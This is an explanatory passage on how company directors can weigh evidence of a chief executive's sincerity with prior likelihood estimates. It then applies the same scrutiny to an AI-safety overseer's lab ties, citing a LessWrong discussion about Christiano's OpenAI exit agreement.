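Directors can mislead themselves even when the chief executive isn't trying to deceive them. A director who admires the chief executive may see a delayed launch as a sacrifice, while one who doesn't may see it as publicity. If the delay just makes both more certain of what they already thought, they have learned nothing from it.

Before the results arrive, each director can write down how likely each outcome would be from a sincere leader and from an insincere one. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. A director might excuse a broken promise by saying that even sincere leaders break such promises half the time. But that would mean they keep only half, so a kept promise would have been weaker evidence of sincerity, with a ratio of 2.5 (50 ÷ 20) instead of 4.

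An overseer's ties to a lab deserve the same scrutiny. One critic in the LessWrong discussion wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways". In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left and had not previously discussed it in public. He also said he holds no OpenAI shares. One commenter had at first taken his silence as evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle, but later found his explanation reasonable. His votes on the safety committee will be better evidence if the minutes record what he knew when he voted.
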